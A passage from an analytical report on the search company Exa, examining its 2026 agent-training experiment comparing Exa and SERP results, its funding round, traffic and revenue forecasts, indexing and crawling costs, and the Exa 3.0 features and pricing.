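| MuSiQue | 15.1 / 14.6 | 0.5 | 31.1 / 30.7 | 0.4 | 27.3 / 25.9 |
| BrowseComp | 2.0 / 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.3 / 3.9 | 0.4 | 3.9 / 5.5 |
| Average | 36.0 / 32.6 | 3.4 | 53.7 / 50.7 | 3.0 | 50.9 / 49.1 |

Training made a big difference with either engine. The small trained model beat one nearly 60 times its size on five of the six benchmarks with Exa and on four with Google results.

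But Exa's average lead shrank slightly during training, as the Exa copy gained 17.7 points and the SERP copy gained 18.1. If training with Exa taught better searching, the lead should have grown. The Exa copy had a little less room to improve, but the gains were also nearly equal as a share of what each copy first got wrong, at 28% and 27%. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the collections that supplied the training questions, Exa's final lead was one point or less.

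### Swapping the engines

Kim and Sridhar also tested this directly by having each trained copy answer with both engines. The average pass@1 scores were:

| | Answering with Exa | Answering with SERP |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.2 | 35.6 |
| Trained with SERP | 56.2 | 54.3 |
| Trained with Exa | 57.3 | 54.3 |

Training with Exa instead of SERP added 1.1 points when the model used Exa to answer and nothing when it used SERP. Answering with Exa instead of SERP added 1.9 points for the SERP-trained copy and 3.0 for the Exa-trained copy. The engine used for answering therefore accounts for at least 1.9 of the 3.0 points between the two original pairings, and possibly all of them.

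Kim and Sridhar write that the Exa-trained copy does better with either search engine. They base this on pass@*k*, but at pass@1 the two copies tie when using SERP. A user who asks an agent one question usually gets one answer, so pass@1 is the more relevant figure.

The swap test and the benchmark table cover the same six benchmarks, but their averages differ. With each copy using its own engine, the Exa copy averages 57.3 and the Google copy 54.3 in the swap test, compared with 53.7 and 50.7 in the benchmark table. Kim and Sridhar don't explain the difference. They may have used other questions or another run, since the swap test's chart for MuSiQue starts at 40%, while the trained copies score only 31% on MuSiQue in the benchmark table. The higher MuSiQue scores alone would account for at least 1.5 points of the 3.6-point difference in averages. Exa leads by 3.0 points in both tests, so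 the mismatch doesn't change the comparison much.

The 1.1-point difference could easily be chance. Kim and Sridhar's error bars for accuracy treat the questions as fixed, so they don't account for chance in which 200 questions were drawn from each benchmark. Kim and Sridhar also measure how often a search returned the answer, and there the engines differ by 3.5 points, plus or minus 1.55. With 240,000 attempts per engine, an interval that wide presumably does account for the choice of questions. If the accuracy figures are about as uncertain, the 3.0-point difference is real and the 1.1-point difference may not be. The paper also reports only one training run per engine, and two runs with the same engine could differ by a point.

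The same problem affects the claim that training with Exa takes fewer tokens. The Exa copy needed 0.58 billion tokens to reach the level that the SERP copy reached with 1.89 billion, or 69% fewer. Most of this difference comes from stopping earlier, because over all 100 steps the Exa run used 1.58 billion tokens, only 16% fewer than the SERP run. The comparison also seems to score each copy on its own engine. If so, the Exa copy had to match about 54 points, but the SERP copy would score 56 if it switched to Exa after training. The Exa copy would need more training to match that, and Kim and Sridhar don't say how much.

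The change in searches per attempt is better evidence that the copies learned different things. They started with almost the same number, 1.14 with Exa and 1.17 with SERP, and ended with 2.71 and 3.18. The SERP copy may have learned a more wasteful habit, or it may have searched again because the results were poor. The number of searches after the swap would help to settle this, but the study doesn't include it.

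Exa has a financial interest in the answer. Its full training run made 224,462 searches, which would cost about $1,600 at its list price of $7 per thousand. In September 2026 Exa (2026) promoted the findings in a webinar for teams that train search agents, and said it works with frontier labs that train on Exa instead of traditional web search.

### Did Exa give the model more to learn from?

Kim and Sridhar's explanation is that Exa supplies a denser learning signal. With the untrained model writing the queries, 36.1% of Exa searches returned a page that contained the answer, against 32.6% of SERP searches. More successful searches should lead to more successful attempts, and the model learns nothing from a question if all 16 attempts get the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search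 by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, give the probability of this for a group of *K* attempts that each succeed with probability *p*:

$$p^K+(1-p)^K$$

If the model gets a question right 5% of the time, all 16 attempts in a group will fail 44% of the time, which makes the group useless for training. If a better search engine raised the success rate to 10%, the share of useless groups would fall to 19%. A small improvement in search could therefore speed up learning considerably on hard questions.

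*Search-GRT* (2026) supports this mechanism. It steers searches towards relevant pages during training, which raised rewards, especially in the first 150 steps. The trained model also did better when it searched all of Wikipedia without this steering. However, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, tried to make the signal denser by rewarding searches that returned the answer even when the model's final answer was wrong. This didn't help consistently, and it slightly lowered accuracy with a seven-billion-parameter model.

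In Exa's experiment, the density of rewards differed little between the two engines before training. The model correctly answered 15.1% of MuSiQue questions with Exa and 14.6% with SERP. The difference on HotpotQA was 3.0 points, but about half of all attempts succeeded with either engine, so rewards weren't especially sparse.

Part of Exa's advantage may come from the SERP service's short lists of results. During training, the service returned fewer than five results for 6.7% of searches, while Exa did so only 12 times. The short lists tended to follow queries that combined several names, such as "Christian Desmares or Luciano Lepinay involved in Timbuktu film". If they were as common when the untrained model searched, and never contained the answer, they would explain up to 2.4 of the 3.5 points by which Exa's searches were more successful. Kim and Sridhar don't name the service, so the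 problem could lie with the service rather than with Google. A full list isn't always better, because an engine that always returns five pages will do so even when none is relevant.

Another possible cause is that Exa returned more text, since the snippets on a Google results page are usually much shorter than 2,000 characters. This is unlikely because, before training, an attempt used 3,703 tokens with Exa and 3,613 with SERP, for nearly the same number of searches.

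Kim and Sridhar illustrate the difference between the engines with a question about when tribes from the homeland of the Rössen culture, a Neolithic people of central Europe, invaded the Roman Empire. Both trained copies first looked up where the culture was, then searched for the invasion. Exa returned Wikipedia's article on the crossing of the Rhine, which gives the expected year, 406. The SERP copy answered 378. But the wording of the queries may have mattered as much as the engine, because the SERP copy's second query still included "Rossen culture", while the Exa copy's listed modern countries instead.

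### Other research on the training engine

Jin and colleagues had run a similar swap a year earlier, with the same outcome on a larger scale. They trained three copies of a model to search Wikipedia. One used BM25, and the other two used an embedding model called E5, one with exact search and the other with a faster approximation. Each copy then answered questions from three benchmarks with all three engines and with Google. Average scores differed by 1.4 points between the best and worst engines for training, and by 19.9 points between the best and worst engines for answering. Google's access to the whole web explains much of the second gap, but the best and worst Wikipedia engines for answering were still 5.2 points apart.

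In one exception, the copy trained with BM25 scored nearly 4 points lower than the other two when the models answered with Google. An engine can also be too bad to learn from, since a model that received random pages during training soon stopped searching.

In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect of training when they varied the collection of pages instead of the search method. A widely used copy of Wikipedia lacked pages that 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions depended on, so they compared it with a completed version:

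| Study | What varied | Effect of the choice in training | Effect of the choice in answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Sridhar | Exa or SERP | 0.0 to 1.1 points | 1.9 to 3.0 points |
| Jin and colleagues | BM25 or E5, plus Google for answering | 1.4 points | 19.9 points |
| Zhao and colleagues, simplest method | incomplete or complete Wikipedia | 3.7 to 5.8 points | 7.5 to 9.6 points |

The training effect came from the unanswerable questions. The model still got about half of them right at least once, probably from memory, and so earned rewards unrelated to its searches. After Zhao and colleagues removed these questions, the choice of collection changed the final score by only 0.2 to 1.0 points, depending on the training method. Exa's 1.1 points are just above that range. A larger index could therefore matter in training if it contains answers that another engine lacks, but HotpotQA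 and MuSiQue take their questions from Wikipedia, which both Exa and Google cover.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval* that what a model learns with one engine doesn't transfer reliably to others. They trained models to rewrite queries. For BM25, a model shortened a question about a basketball player's team to "Dwyane Wade current", while for an embedding model trained on Wikipedia passages, it imitated an encyclopedia entry. However, they infer this from differences in wording, not from accuracy after a swap. In Exa's swap, the SERP-trained copy scored higher on Exa than on the engine it had trained with. Exa and Google may be similar enough for the same queries to work on both.

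*CuSearch* (2026) offers more direct evidence that some learning is specific to an engine. It describes a way to select training attempts for a small model, which was trained with a language model imitating the search engine. In tests that also used an imitated engine, this raised accuracy by 11.8 points over the standard method. With live Google results, the gain was 5.1 points, less than half as large, though an imitation differs from Google far more than Exa does.

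Training can also make up for a weak search tool. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared grep, which matches exact text, with colgrep, which searches by meaning, for finding the files that a programmer has to change. Colgrep comes from LightOn, which employs several of the researchers. Before training, a small model found 57% of the right files with colgrep and 26% with grep. After learning to imitate a stronger model and 500 steps of reinforcement learning, it found 73% with colgrep and 71% with grep. Exa's lead over SERP didn't shrink like this in 100 steps, but a longer run might reduce it.

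If the search engine a model uses when answering questions matters most, a lab could train with a cheap engine and switch to a better one afterwards. Training on the live web is expensive enough that Zhao and colleagues, who made about 100 training runs, didn't use web search at all. Coelho and colleagues trained a model on a fixed snapshot of the web and tested it with live Google results. The model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, answered 66% of questions correctly across seven multi-step benchmarks, matching or beating earlier systems of up to seven billion parameters. They didn't train a second copy on live results, so it isn't clear how much accuracy, if any, they lost by training on the snapshot.

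## 20 May 2026: the $250 million round and what it is meant to pay for

On 20 May 2026, a week after publishing the training experiment, Exa announced that it had raised $250 million, giving it the money to train larger models of its own. Andreessen Horowitz led the Series C round, which valued Exa at $2.2 billion. (In his essay for Andreessen Horowitz's newsletter, Bryk gives the amount raised as $225 million.) Latham & Watkins (2026) lists Benchmark, Lightspeed and Y Combinator as the other investors. According to Latham & Watkins (2025), all three also invested in the Series B in September 2025, along with Nvidia's venture arm, which is not on the 2026 list.

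Exa's valuation had more than tripled in eight months, from $700 million to $2.2 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen-Backed AI Search Startup Exa Valued at $2.2 Billion* (2026). The investors bought about 11% of the company if the $2.2 billion includes the $250 million they put in, and about 10% if it doesn't.

Bryk says Exa will use the money to train a "next-gen class of models", expand its infrastructure to handle hundreds of thousands of searches per second, and hire more people. Exa had already recruited Meta's head of retrieval infrastructure, a former head of search backend at the Russian search company Yandex, and a research team from Google. Marcus Holm, the president of the software company LaunchDarkly, was joining to lead a worldwide sales organisation.

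Bryk doesn't give the new models' size or architecture, the computing power they will need or any dates. He also doesn't say how the money will be split between training, servers and salaries. SiliconANGLE's *Exa Labs raises $250M at $2.2B valuation for its AI search tools* (2026) describes the round as a way to buy more infrastructure. Exa's 144-GPU cluster cost $5 million, so at the same price per GPU, $100 million would buy about 2,900.

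Exa and its lead investor, Andreessen Horowitz, make nearly the same case for spending this much. *Investing in Exa* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), written by four people at the firm, argues that agents will search thousands of times more than people do and ask harder questions. It concludes that serving agents reliably and cheaply requires a company that controls its entire search system. Its example of a hard job is a bank's check on a new customer, which may mean scanning millions of pages.

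The claim about harder questions is true of some customers. Wang and colleagues write that agents' queries can be paragraphs long, but most queries in agents' logs are short, and a hard task leads to more searches rather than longer ones. So the case depends mostly on the number of searches.

### A thousand times Google

Bryk gives several versions of his forecast. In the announcement, he predicts that language models' searches will reach 1,000 times today's number of Google searches "in the next few years", and later thousands of times Google's total. In the newsletter essay, he compares agents with humans instead of with Google. The first version is the easiest to test because Google has published a figure for its searches.

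Google gets more than 5 trillion searches a year. Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* reported this in March 2025 as Google's first new figure since 2016, when the company confirmed at least 2 trillion. Think with Google, the company's marketing site, repeated the figure in a review of 2025. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) said queries were still growing but gave no new total.

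A year has 31.5 million seconds, so 5 trillion searches a year is 159,000 a second, or 187,000 using an outside estimate of 5.9 trillion. "Hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000. The figure for Exa's current traffic, about 2 billion requests a month, is one Bryk gave in October 2026.

| | Searches per second | Searches per year |
|---|---|---|
| Exa in October 2026 | 770 | 24 billion |
| Google, at least | 159,000 | 5 trillion |
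| Exa's planned capacity, at its lowest | 200,000 | 6.3 trillion |
| 1,000 times Google | 159 million | 5,000 trillion |

Exa is therefore planning capacity for slightly more than Google's average traffic, and 260 times Exa's own. Comparing capacity with average traffic makes the plan look somewhat bigger than it is, because capacity has to cover the busiest moments. If peak traffic is twice the average, a system that can handle 200,000 searches a second will serve only 100,000 a second on average.

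Exa's planned capacity is still tiny compared with the forecast. If agents did make 159 million searches a second, Exa could answer one in 800 of them, or one in 176 if "hundreds of thousands" means as many as 900,000 a second. The expansion doesn't depend on the forecast coming true, and would make just as much sense if agents only ever made as many searches as Google handles.

The forecast of 5,000 trillion searches a year comes to about 1,700 a day for every person alive. If a hard question takes 30 searches, each person would need an agent to research about 56 hard questions a day. But agents can also search when nobody has asked a question. A program that looks for news about a million companies every hour makes 8.8 billion searches a year, and about 570,000 such programs would be enough to meet the forecast.

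At $7 per thousand searches, however, each of those programs would cost $61 million a year. Hardly anyone would pay that to learn that most of the companies had no news, so the forecast depends on the price of search. An AI company quoted by Wang and colleagues says it would probably search every time if it could, but is limited by GPUs, latency and cost.

Bryk also predicts that agents will search the web more than humans in 2026, which is much easier to believe. Google handles about 14 billion searches a day. Amani and colleagues found that chatbots made a median of two to four searches per prompt. At three each, chatbots would need 4.6 billion such prompts a day to match Google. Pichai said that Google's AI Mode, which answers searches with a language model, had over a billion monthly users and that the Gemini app had 950 million. Four or five such prompts a day from each of a billion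 people would be enough, before counting coding or research agents. That is a lot for an average user, and Bryk cites no count of agents' searches. Google's total also includes some of those searches, since Pichai says that AI Mode increases the number of Search queries.

Little of this traffic has to go to Exa. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer web search through their own model APIs, according to Sacra's profile of the company. Exa handles 24 billion requests a year, about half a per cent of Google's count, so if agents do search more than people this year, nearly all of their searches don't go through Exa.

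### What the searches would earn

At $7 per thousand, 200,000 searches a second would bring in:

$$200{,}000\times 31{,}536{,}000\times\frac{\$7}{1{,}000}\approx\$44\text{ billion a year}$$

This is about a fifth of the roughly $225 billion that Google's search business earned in 2025, and more than 400 times Exa's revenue. Sacra estimates that Exa's annualised revenue (usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) reached $100 million in September 2026, up from $14 million at the end of 2025 and $1.9 million at the end of 2024.

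A month later, in October, Bryk gave a matching figure. He said Exa had passed $100 million in annualised revenue and had grown almost tenfold a year for three years (Faisal, 2026, *Exa in Talks to Raise Series D at Around a $7 Billion*). The match is reassuring, but it may not be independent confirmation, because Sacra could have got its number from Exa.

Dividing Bryk's $100 million by his 24 billion requests suggests that customers pay roughly $4.17 per thousand. Deep searches, at $12 to $15 per thousand, raise this average, and page retrievals, at $1 per thousand, lower it if they are counted as requests. The average is well below the $7 per thousand that Exa lists for ordinary searches. Large customers probably negotiate discounts, and some requests may be free.

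In Sacra's *Product manager at Ecosia on building AI-powered summaries with search*, however, the manager puts the Berlin search engine's spending on Exa at about $300,000 a month for some 500,000 queries a day. That is $20 per thousand queries, nearly three times the list price, so Ecosia was presumably buying more than plain search. The annual total would be $3.6 million, a quarter of Sacra's estimate of Exa's annual revenue at the end of 2025. Either Exa depended heavily on Ecosia at some point, or the spending figure or the revenue estimate is inaccurate.

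There are already signs that the list price won't last at high volume. *Exa 3.0 Search API Tops Perplexity, Brave and Parallel on 8 Benchmarks* (Sutter, 2026) reports that Exa introduced a cheaper service, Lite, in October 2026 at $4 per thousand searches. The default service stayed at $7. At $4, the same 200,000 searches a second would bring in $25 billion a year.

Switching search engines is also easy. Cloudflare's *Introducing Web Search API* (2026) describes a service, launched in October, that sells searches by Exa and two competitors, Ceramic.ai and Linkup, at each company's list price. In Cloudflare's sample code, a single word in the request sets the search engine, so a developer who spends millions on search can test all three on the same queries in an afternoon.

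Bryk's own forecasts require a far larger price cut. At $7 per thousand, 5,000 trillion searches would cost $35 trillion, around 30% of the world's annual output. Bryk also predicts that agentic search will be a bigger business than Google's search ads by the early 2030s. If it earned the same $225 billion from 5,000 trillion searches, the price would be 4.5 cents per thousand, about 1/155 of today's.

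The business prediction could come true without the thousandfold growth. Google earns about $45 per thousand searches from advertisers, more than six times the $7 Exa charges developers. At Exa's price, agents would have to make 32 trillion searches a year to match Google's search revenue, or 6.4 times Google's present volume. I find that much more believable than 1,000 times, but it assumes that the price stays at $7 as the volume grows.

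### What the capacity would cost

Exa hasn't published the cost of a search, but it can be roughly estimated from the parts of its system described so far. The estimate assumes an index of 20 billion pages, a query of 17 tokens, an embedding model with seven billion parameters and a reranker with 500 million. It also assumes that the reranker processes 80 candidate pages, cut to 500 tokens each. These sizes are guesses, and a different reranker would change the last row a lot.

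| Step | Work per search | Needed for 200,000 searches a second |
|---|---|---|
| Embed the query | 2.4 × 10¹¹ operations | a third of the 144-GPU cluster at its theoretical peak |
| Scan one page in a thousand at 32 bytes each | 640 megabytes read from memory | 1,280 servers that each read 100 gigabytes a second |
| Rerank 80 candidates | 4 × 10¹³ operations | 56 such clusters at their theoretical peak |

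Reranking takes most of the compute because the engine embeds one short query but must run 40,000 tokens of candidate text through the reranker. If the clusters ran at half their peak speed, which is more realistic, the last step would need 112 of them. They would cost $560 million at the price Exa paid in 2025, which is more than twice the $250 million round and doesn't include training new models.

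So Exa probably can't buy this capacity in advance with the $250 million, at least not if it runs a reranker of this size on every search. It doesn't have to, because the same reranker would use less than half of one cluster at October's traffic, and Exa can add hardware as paying customers arrive. If traffic keeps growing tenfold a year, it will reach 200,000 searches a second in early 2029.

Spread over four years, $560 million of hardware comes to about 2 cents per thousand searches. That excludes crawling, storage, electricity, staff and the servers that sit idle outside busy hours. Still, the gap between 2 cents and $7 leaves competitors a lot of room to undercut each other. The 4.5 cents implied by Bryk's forecasts would leave very little room unless hardware gets cheaper or Exa reranks less. A smaller model trained to do the same job would help, which is one practical reason to spend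 on research and servers together.

Investors have meanwhile raised their valuation of the company. If revenue grew at a steady rate between Sacra's figures for December and September, it was about $40 million a year in May, and the $2.2 billion valuation was 55 times that. In November 2026 the newsletter Newcomer reported talks on a further round, led by Menlo Ventures, at a valuation of about $7 billion. Faisal notes that neither company has confirmed the talks. That valuation would be 70 times annualised revenue, the same multiple as in September 2025, when Exa's revenue was a tenth as large.

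### Owning an index or renting one

In the announcement, Bryk argues that wrappers "cannot compete on quality/latency/cost". The latency argument, which Bryk had already made when Exa Fast came out, is the most convincing of the three.

Whether Exa is cheaper than a service that resells Google's results depends on the service. Sacra puts SerpApi's price for those results at about $25 per thousand searches, five times what Exa charged at the time. But Serper, which also sells Google results, advertised $1 or less per thousand in 2025. A service that copies Google's results doesn't pay for a crawler, an index or a research team.

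As evidence of quality, Bryk says that Exa was worse than Google at code search six months earlier and that nearly every coding agent now uses it. This shows that Exa can improve quickly when it trains a model for one kind of search, whereas a wrapper can't improve Google's search this way. Exa's adoption doesn't show that it is now better than Google, because developers may have picked it for being faster, returning the text they needed or being for sale.

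That last reason is the strongest argument for owning an index, and Bryk hardly uses it. A wrapper can lose its supplier. Microsoft closed its Bing Search API in August 2025, about three months after telling customers. The replacement it recommended passes Bing results to a language model inside Microsoft's cloud, at $35 per thousand requests, and doesn't hand the raw results to the developer. A company that had built its own ranking on top of Bing's had nothing left to rank. (Some large customers with separate contracts kept their access.)

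Google has never sold its search results in bulk without restrictions. Sacra calls Google's official API, Custom Search, the default for basic needs, but Google has limited it to 10,000 paid queries a day, a number Exa handles in 13 seconds. Most sellers of Google results therefore scrape them, which means copying them from Google's pages without permission.

Google has made scraping its results harder. In September 2025 it stopped letting a single request return 100 results, so a scraper now needs ten requests to get the same list. This hardly affects a chatbot that reads the top five results, but it multiplies the cost of the exhaustive searches that investors and recruiters want. In December 2025 Google sued SerpApi, alleging that it had bypassed technical protections to copy results on a huge scale. If Google wins, other scrapers could face the same claim, and their customers would need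 another source of results.

The law could also help wrappers. In September 2025 the judge in the US antitrust case against Google ordered the company to give qualified competitors some of its index data and to sell them search results for a limited period. Google appealed. A wrapper with a lawful contract for Google's results would be much harder to dismiss than one that scrapes them, although it would still depend on a supplier that was selling only under a court order.

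Other companies besides Exa avoid this dependence. Brave has its own index and charges $5 per thousand requests, according to Sacra. Keenable and Perplexity also sell search from their own indexes. Parallel is harder to classify. It advertises a proprietary web index, which is a reason not to count it as a wrapper, but a company can run an index and still buy results to fill the gaps. Sacra groups Parallel with Exa because both offer APIs designed for AI, regardless of who owns the index.

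Owning an index does not by itself give Exa an advantage over these rivals. Exa needs better pages, better models or lower costs. Sacra lists better open embedding models among Exa's risks, because they would let competitors reach similar quality without years of research. In that case the index would matter more than the models, since nobody can download an up-to-date crawl of the web.

### What it costs to keep an index

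The expense depends on how often a crawler revisits pages as well as how many there are. Visiting 20 billion pages once a month means downloading 7,700 a second, and visiting them once a day means 231,000 a second. At 100 kilobytes a page, each pass moves two million gigabytes. Exa's crawlers track over 500 billion addresses, and fetching all of those monthly would take 193,000 downloads a second, nearly as many as the searches per second Exa hopes to serve.

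A sensible crawler visits some pages more often than others. It might check a news site's front page every few minutes and an old manual twice a year, based on how often each has changed before. This reduces the number of visits but leaves some stored information out of date, because a price or a job title can change the day after a visit. After crawling, Exa needs to update what it stores. Every pass would take weeks on its cluster if it also computed new embeddings for unchanged pages. According to SiliconANGLE, Exa wrote software called exa-d for this stage, which spreads the processing over many GPUs and avoids rewriting files unnecessarily when a record changes.

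Some delays in crawling the web don't go away with more money. Crawlers are expected to limit how fast they request pages so that they don't overload a website. At one page a second, a site with ten million pages takes 116 days to download. Exa could buy a thousand more servers and the download would still take 116 days, unless the site agreed to a faster rate or supplied the data directly.

The site may also refuse to let Exa crawl it. Publishers have long accepted Google's crawler because Google sends them readers, and a site that blocks it disappears from the world's largest search engine. Exa offers publishers much less, because its customers are programs that take the text and often never send a person to the page. A publisher that depends on advertising or subscriptions therefore loses little by blocking Exa. Exa also stores and sells passages from the pages, which raises a copyright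 question that a plain link doesn't. Latham & Watkins' team for the Series C included a copyright lawyer, though that isn't evidence of a dispute.

Much of this access runs through Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites. In July 2025 Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers and started testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers for each page they take. Cloudflare also keeps a list of verified bots. To have a bot listed, its operator must identify it in a way that websites can check, state its purpose and respect robots.txt, the file in which a site sets out where crawlers may go. In August 2025 Cloudflare removed Perplexity from the list and accused it of disguising its crawler to get around blocks, which Perplexity disputed.

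Exa and the other two search companies in Cloudflare's new service have committed to the verified-bot standards. This makes sites more likely to let Exa's crawler in, but a site's owner can still block a verified bot or charge it for access. A crawler that follows the rules then has to leave the page out or pay. A wrapper, which has no index of its own, may still get the page's title and a snippet from Google, because the publisher let Google in, so it can cover these pages better than Exa does.

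If payment became normal, it could cost Exa a lot. If a tenth of those 20 billion pages charged a tenth of a cent per visit, visiting each of them once would cost $2 million. Visiting them monthly would cost $24 million a year, about a quarter of Exa's annualised revenue in September 2026. Exa could visit them less often, but the publishers most likely to charge are those whose pages change every day.

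## June to November 2026: Exa 3.0 and a larger index

On 19 October 2026, five months after the funding round, Exa released Exa 3.0. In its announcement, reprinted in Releasebot's *Exa Release Notes* (2026), the company credits the better results to three changes. It trained a larger embedding model, using more computing power and data than for any earlier one, and added billions of documents to its index. It also made Dynamic Highlights, a new way of choosing passages, available to all customers.

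Exa doesn't say this is the "next-gen class of models" that Bryk promised in May, but the dates make that a reasonable inference, since Exa wrote in May that it would scale up model training "in the coming months". However, a class of models could mean more than one embedding model, and part of the promised work may still be unfinished.

Sutter notes that Exa hasn't disclosed the new model's size. "More than any previous model" could mean slightly more than Exa 2.1 or a hundred times more. Because Exa released the three changes together, a good score for Exa 3.0 doesn't show how much the larger model contributed.

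### Reading all the results together

Exa's original highlights model processed each page separately, which wasted space when several pages contained the same fact. A fixed allowance per page also cut off text from the best page while still giving space to poor ones. Exa's *Dynamic Highlights* (2026), which introduced the replacement as a research preview on 28 August, gives the example of an agent looking up the mayor of San Francisco. Nine tokens on one page answer the question, but most search tools return more than 10,000.

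The new method has four steps:

1. The engine finds and ranks pages as before.
2. It joins their texts into one long document.
3. A model processes this document in a single pass and selects the tokens that are useful for the query. Since its input includes every page, its choices on one page can depend on the others.
4. The engine returns the selected passages. All pages share one budget, so a good page can take up most of it and an irrelevant page can get nothing.

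Suppose an agent asks when a bridge reopens and who may use it, and the search finds three pages. (The pages and token counts are made up.) The old method allows 30 tokens per page, and the new one allows 90 across all three.

| Page | Contents | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| City notice | reopens on 3 May (15 tokens); cars and buses only at first (15); lorries from July (20) | the date, cars and buses | all three facts |
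| Newspaper | reopens on 3 May (15); cyclists from 10 May (15) | both facts | cyclists only |
| Travel blog | reopens on 3 May (15); history of the bridge (40) | the date and some history | nothing |
| Total | | 90 tokens | 65 tokens |

The old method returns the date three times and leaves out the rule for lorries. The new one returns every relevant fact once, in 28% fewer tokens.

However, the agent can no longer tell that three pages agree on the date. This matters little if the newspaper and the blog copied the city's notice, but independent agreement is useful evidence. The task is harder if a blog gives the date as 5 May. The model would have to recognise the contradiction and keep the sentence, even though it looks almost the same as the others. Exa hasn't explained how the model treats such cases.

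A single pass can also take more computation. In a standard transformer, the model compares each token with all the others in its input. Ten separate pages of 2,000 tokens require 10 × 2,000², or 40 million, comparisons in each layer, while one document of 20,000 tokens requires 400 million. The rest of the model's computation doesn't grow in this way, and Exa may use a design that needs less computation. By October Exa had made the model "substantially faster and cheaper to run", and it doesn't charge extra for the feature.

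Exa's figures for the savings use two different baselines:

| Saving | Change in quality | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 95% fewer tokens | "improving", without a figure | full text of the pages |
| 40% better token efficiency, with one search | +3.8% | standard highlights, with a budget of 12,000 characters |
| 30% fewer tokens, for agents that search repeatedly | +2.1% | standard highlights |

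Exa's changelog entry for the same day has somewhat different numbers. It lists a 49% efficiency gain and 2.4% higher quality for a single search, and a 30% saving and 1% higher quality for agents. Exa doesn't explain the difference, but both versions suggest a real saving with no loss of quality.

The 95% figure, which Exa repeated in October, is the least informative. In May Exa was already advertising extraction models that cut token counts more than 20 times, and a 20-fold cut is 95%. But in August it said standard highlights cut them only fivefold. By those figures, 20,000 tokens of full text would shrink to 4,000 with the old method and 1,000 with the new one, a further saving of 75%. The direct comparison showed a much smaller saving, so the fivefold and 95% figures probably come from different tests or budgets. Developers who already use highlights can expect a saving closer to 30%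 to 49%.

Exa found that reasoning can take up more than half of an agent's tokens, and that an agent runs longer when it doesn't find what it needs. A short set of passages that omits the answer may therefore cost more than a longer set that contains it.

### Lite and Auto

Lite, the $4 service, arrived with Exa 3.0 and searches the same index as Auto, the $7 default. Auto uses more computation than Lite does to find candidates, rank them and choose passages. Lite returns Exa's stored copy of a page and never fetches a fresh one. It also accepts fewer settings and rejects any request that includes an unsupported one.

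According to Exa's changelog, Lite "runs the same search as `fast`", the service that Exa launched in July 2025. Exa now classes Fast, Instant and Deep (Reasoning) as legacy services but still sells them at their old prices. A developer who uses Fast can switch to Lite by changing one word in the request and pay 43% less for the same search, unless their program needs a setting that Lite lacks.

Auto's extra computation buys surprisingly little in Exa's own tests. On 13 November Exa opened a European version of its service in Stockholm, for customers who can't send their queries to the United States. It copied its main web index there and uses the same models. To check that quality was equal, it ran four benchmarks with both services in both regions. These are the scores that Releasebot reprints, converted to a scale of 100:

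| Benchmark | Lite, US | Auto, US | Lite, EU | Auto, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA | 86.7 | 87.6 | 86.7 | 88.0 |
| ATLAS | 45.5 | 49.7 | 47.9 | 46.9 |
| Live BrowseComp | 54.6 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.0 |
| FinSearchComp | 66.5 | 65.5 | 68.5 | 65.5 |
| Average | 63.3 | 64.6 | 64.8 | 64.1 |

Auto averages 64.4 over both regions and Lite 64.1, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, though Auto costs 75% more. Lite scored higher on MultiLoko, a set of questions about local matters in dozens of languages, with 69.6% to Auto's 67.8%, according to Exa's *The highest quality search API at every latency*, a product page from late November.

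These tests may understate Auto's value. An agent that can search again can make up for a weak first result, but a program that searches only once can't. Auto also fetches fresh pages, which matters for prices and news. But a developer with an ordinary research agent has good reason to try Lite first.

The product page lists Lite's response time as about 200 milliseconds, but its MultiLoko chart shows 454 milliseconds. Network delay or longer passages could account for some of the gap.

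### Two trillion addresses and 100 billion pages

Exa measures the size of its index in tracked URLs and served pages. Tracked URLs are addresses its crawler knows of, perhaps only because another page links to them. Served pages are those Exa has processed and can return.

| Date | Tracked URLs | Served pages |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | not given | tens of billions |
| May 2026 | over 500 billion | not given |
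| 17 August 2026 | 1.4 trillion | 100 billion |
| 19 October 2026 | over 2 trillion | 100 billion |
| 29 October 2026 | not given | over 130 billion |

The first row comes from Exa's launch of version 2.0, and the August figures come from a post, described in Plushcap's *August 2026 Summaries* (2026), about Exa's deal with the browser Firefox. Tracked addresses quadrupled between May and October, but Exa can answer a query only from served pages. In October it could return about one page for every 20 addresses it tracked. This gap isn't necessarily a failing, because many addresses lead to duplicates, empty pages or spam.

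The last row is hard to reconcile with the one above it. Growth from 100 to 130 billion pages in ten days would mean three billion new pages a day. Exa crawls 3.5 billion pages a day, so about six in seven would have had to be new pages instead of updates to old ones. More likely, Exa rounded the earlier number down or counted differently in its post on monitoring. In late November the product page still listed "100B+".

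At 3.5 billion pages a day, Exa takes 29 days to visit 100 billion pages once. If it spreads its visits evenly, a stored copy is at most about a month old, and about two weeks on average. Visiting all two trillion addresses would take a year and a half. If a stored copy is too old, a developer can use Auto to fetch a new one.

A larger index also means that re-embedding every page with a new model takes more computation. Under the earlier guesses of 1,000 tokens per page and a model with seven billion parameters, the 144-GPU cluster of 2025 would need 113 days to embed 100 billion pages at its theoretical peak, and more than seven months at half that speed. Exa 3.0 came out five months after the round, so Exa has probably added a lot of hardware, unless the model is smaller or processes only part of each page.

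Bryk's target is a "Google-scale" index in early 2027. Google's index held about 400 billion documents in 2020, according to Nayak's testimony in the antitrust case, and it may have changed a lot since. To reach that number, Exa would have to serve four times as many pages as in October. The trillions of addresses it tracks will count toward that total only if Exa downloads, processes and keeps the pages.

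### Places, podcasts and the web of the past

Part of the growth comes from structured data, which Exa added mainly for personal assistants. By November the index included:

- 211 million places, such as restaurants and clinics, with addresses, opening hours and ratings
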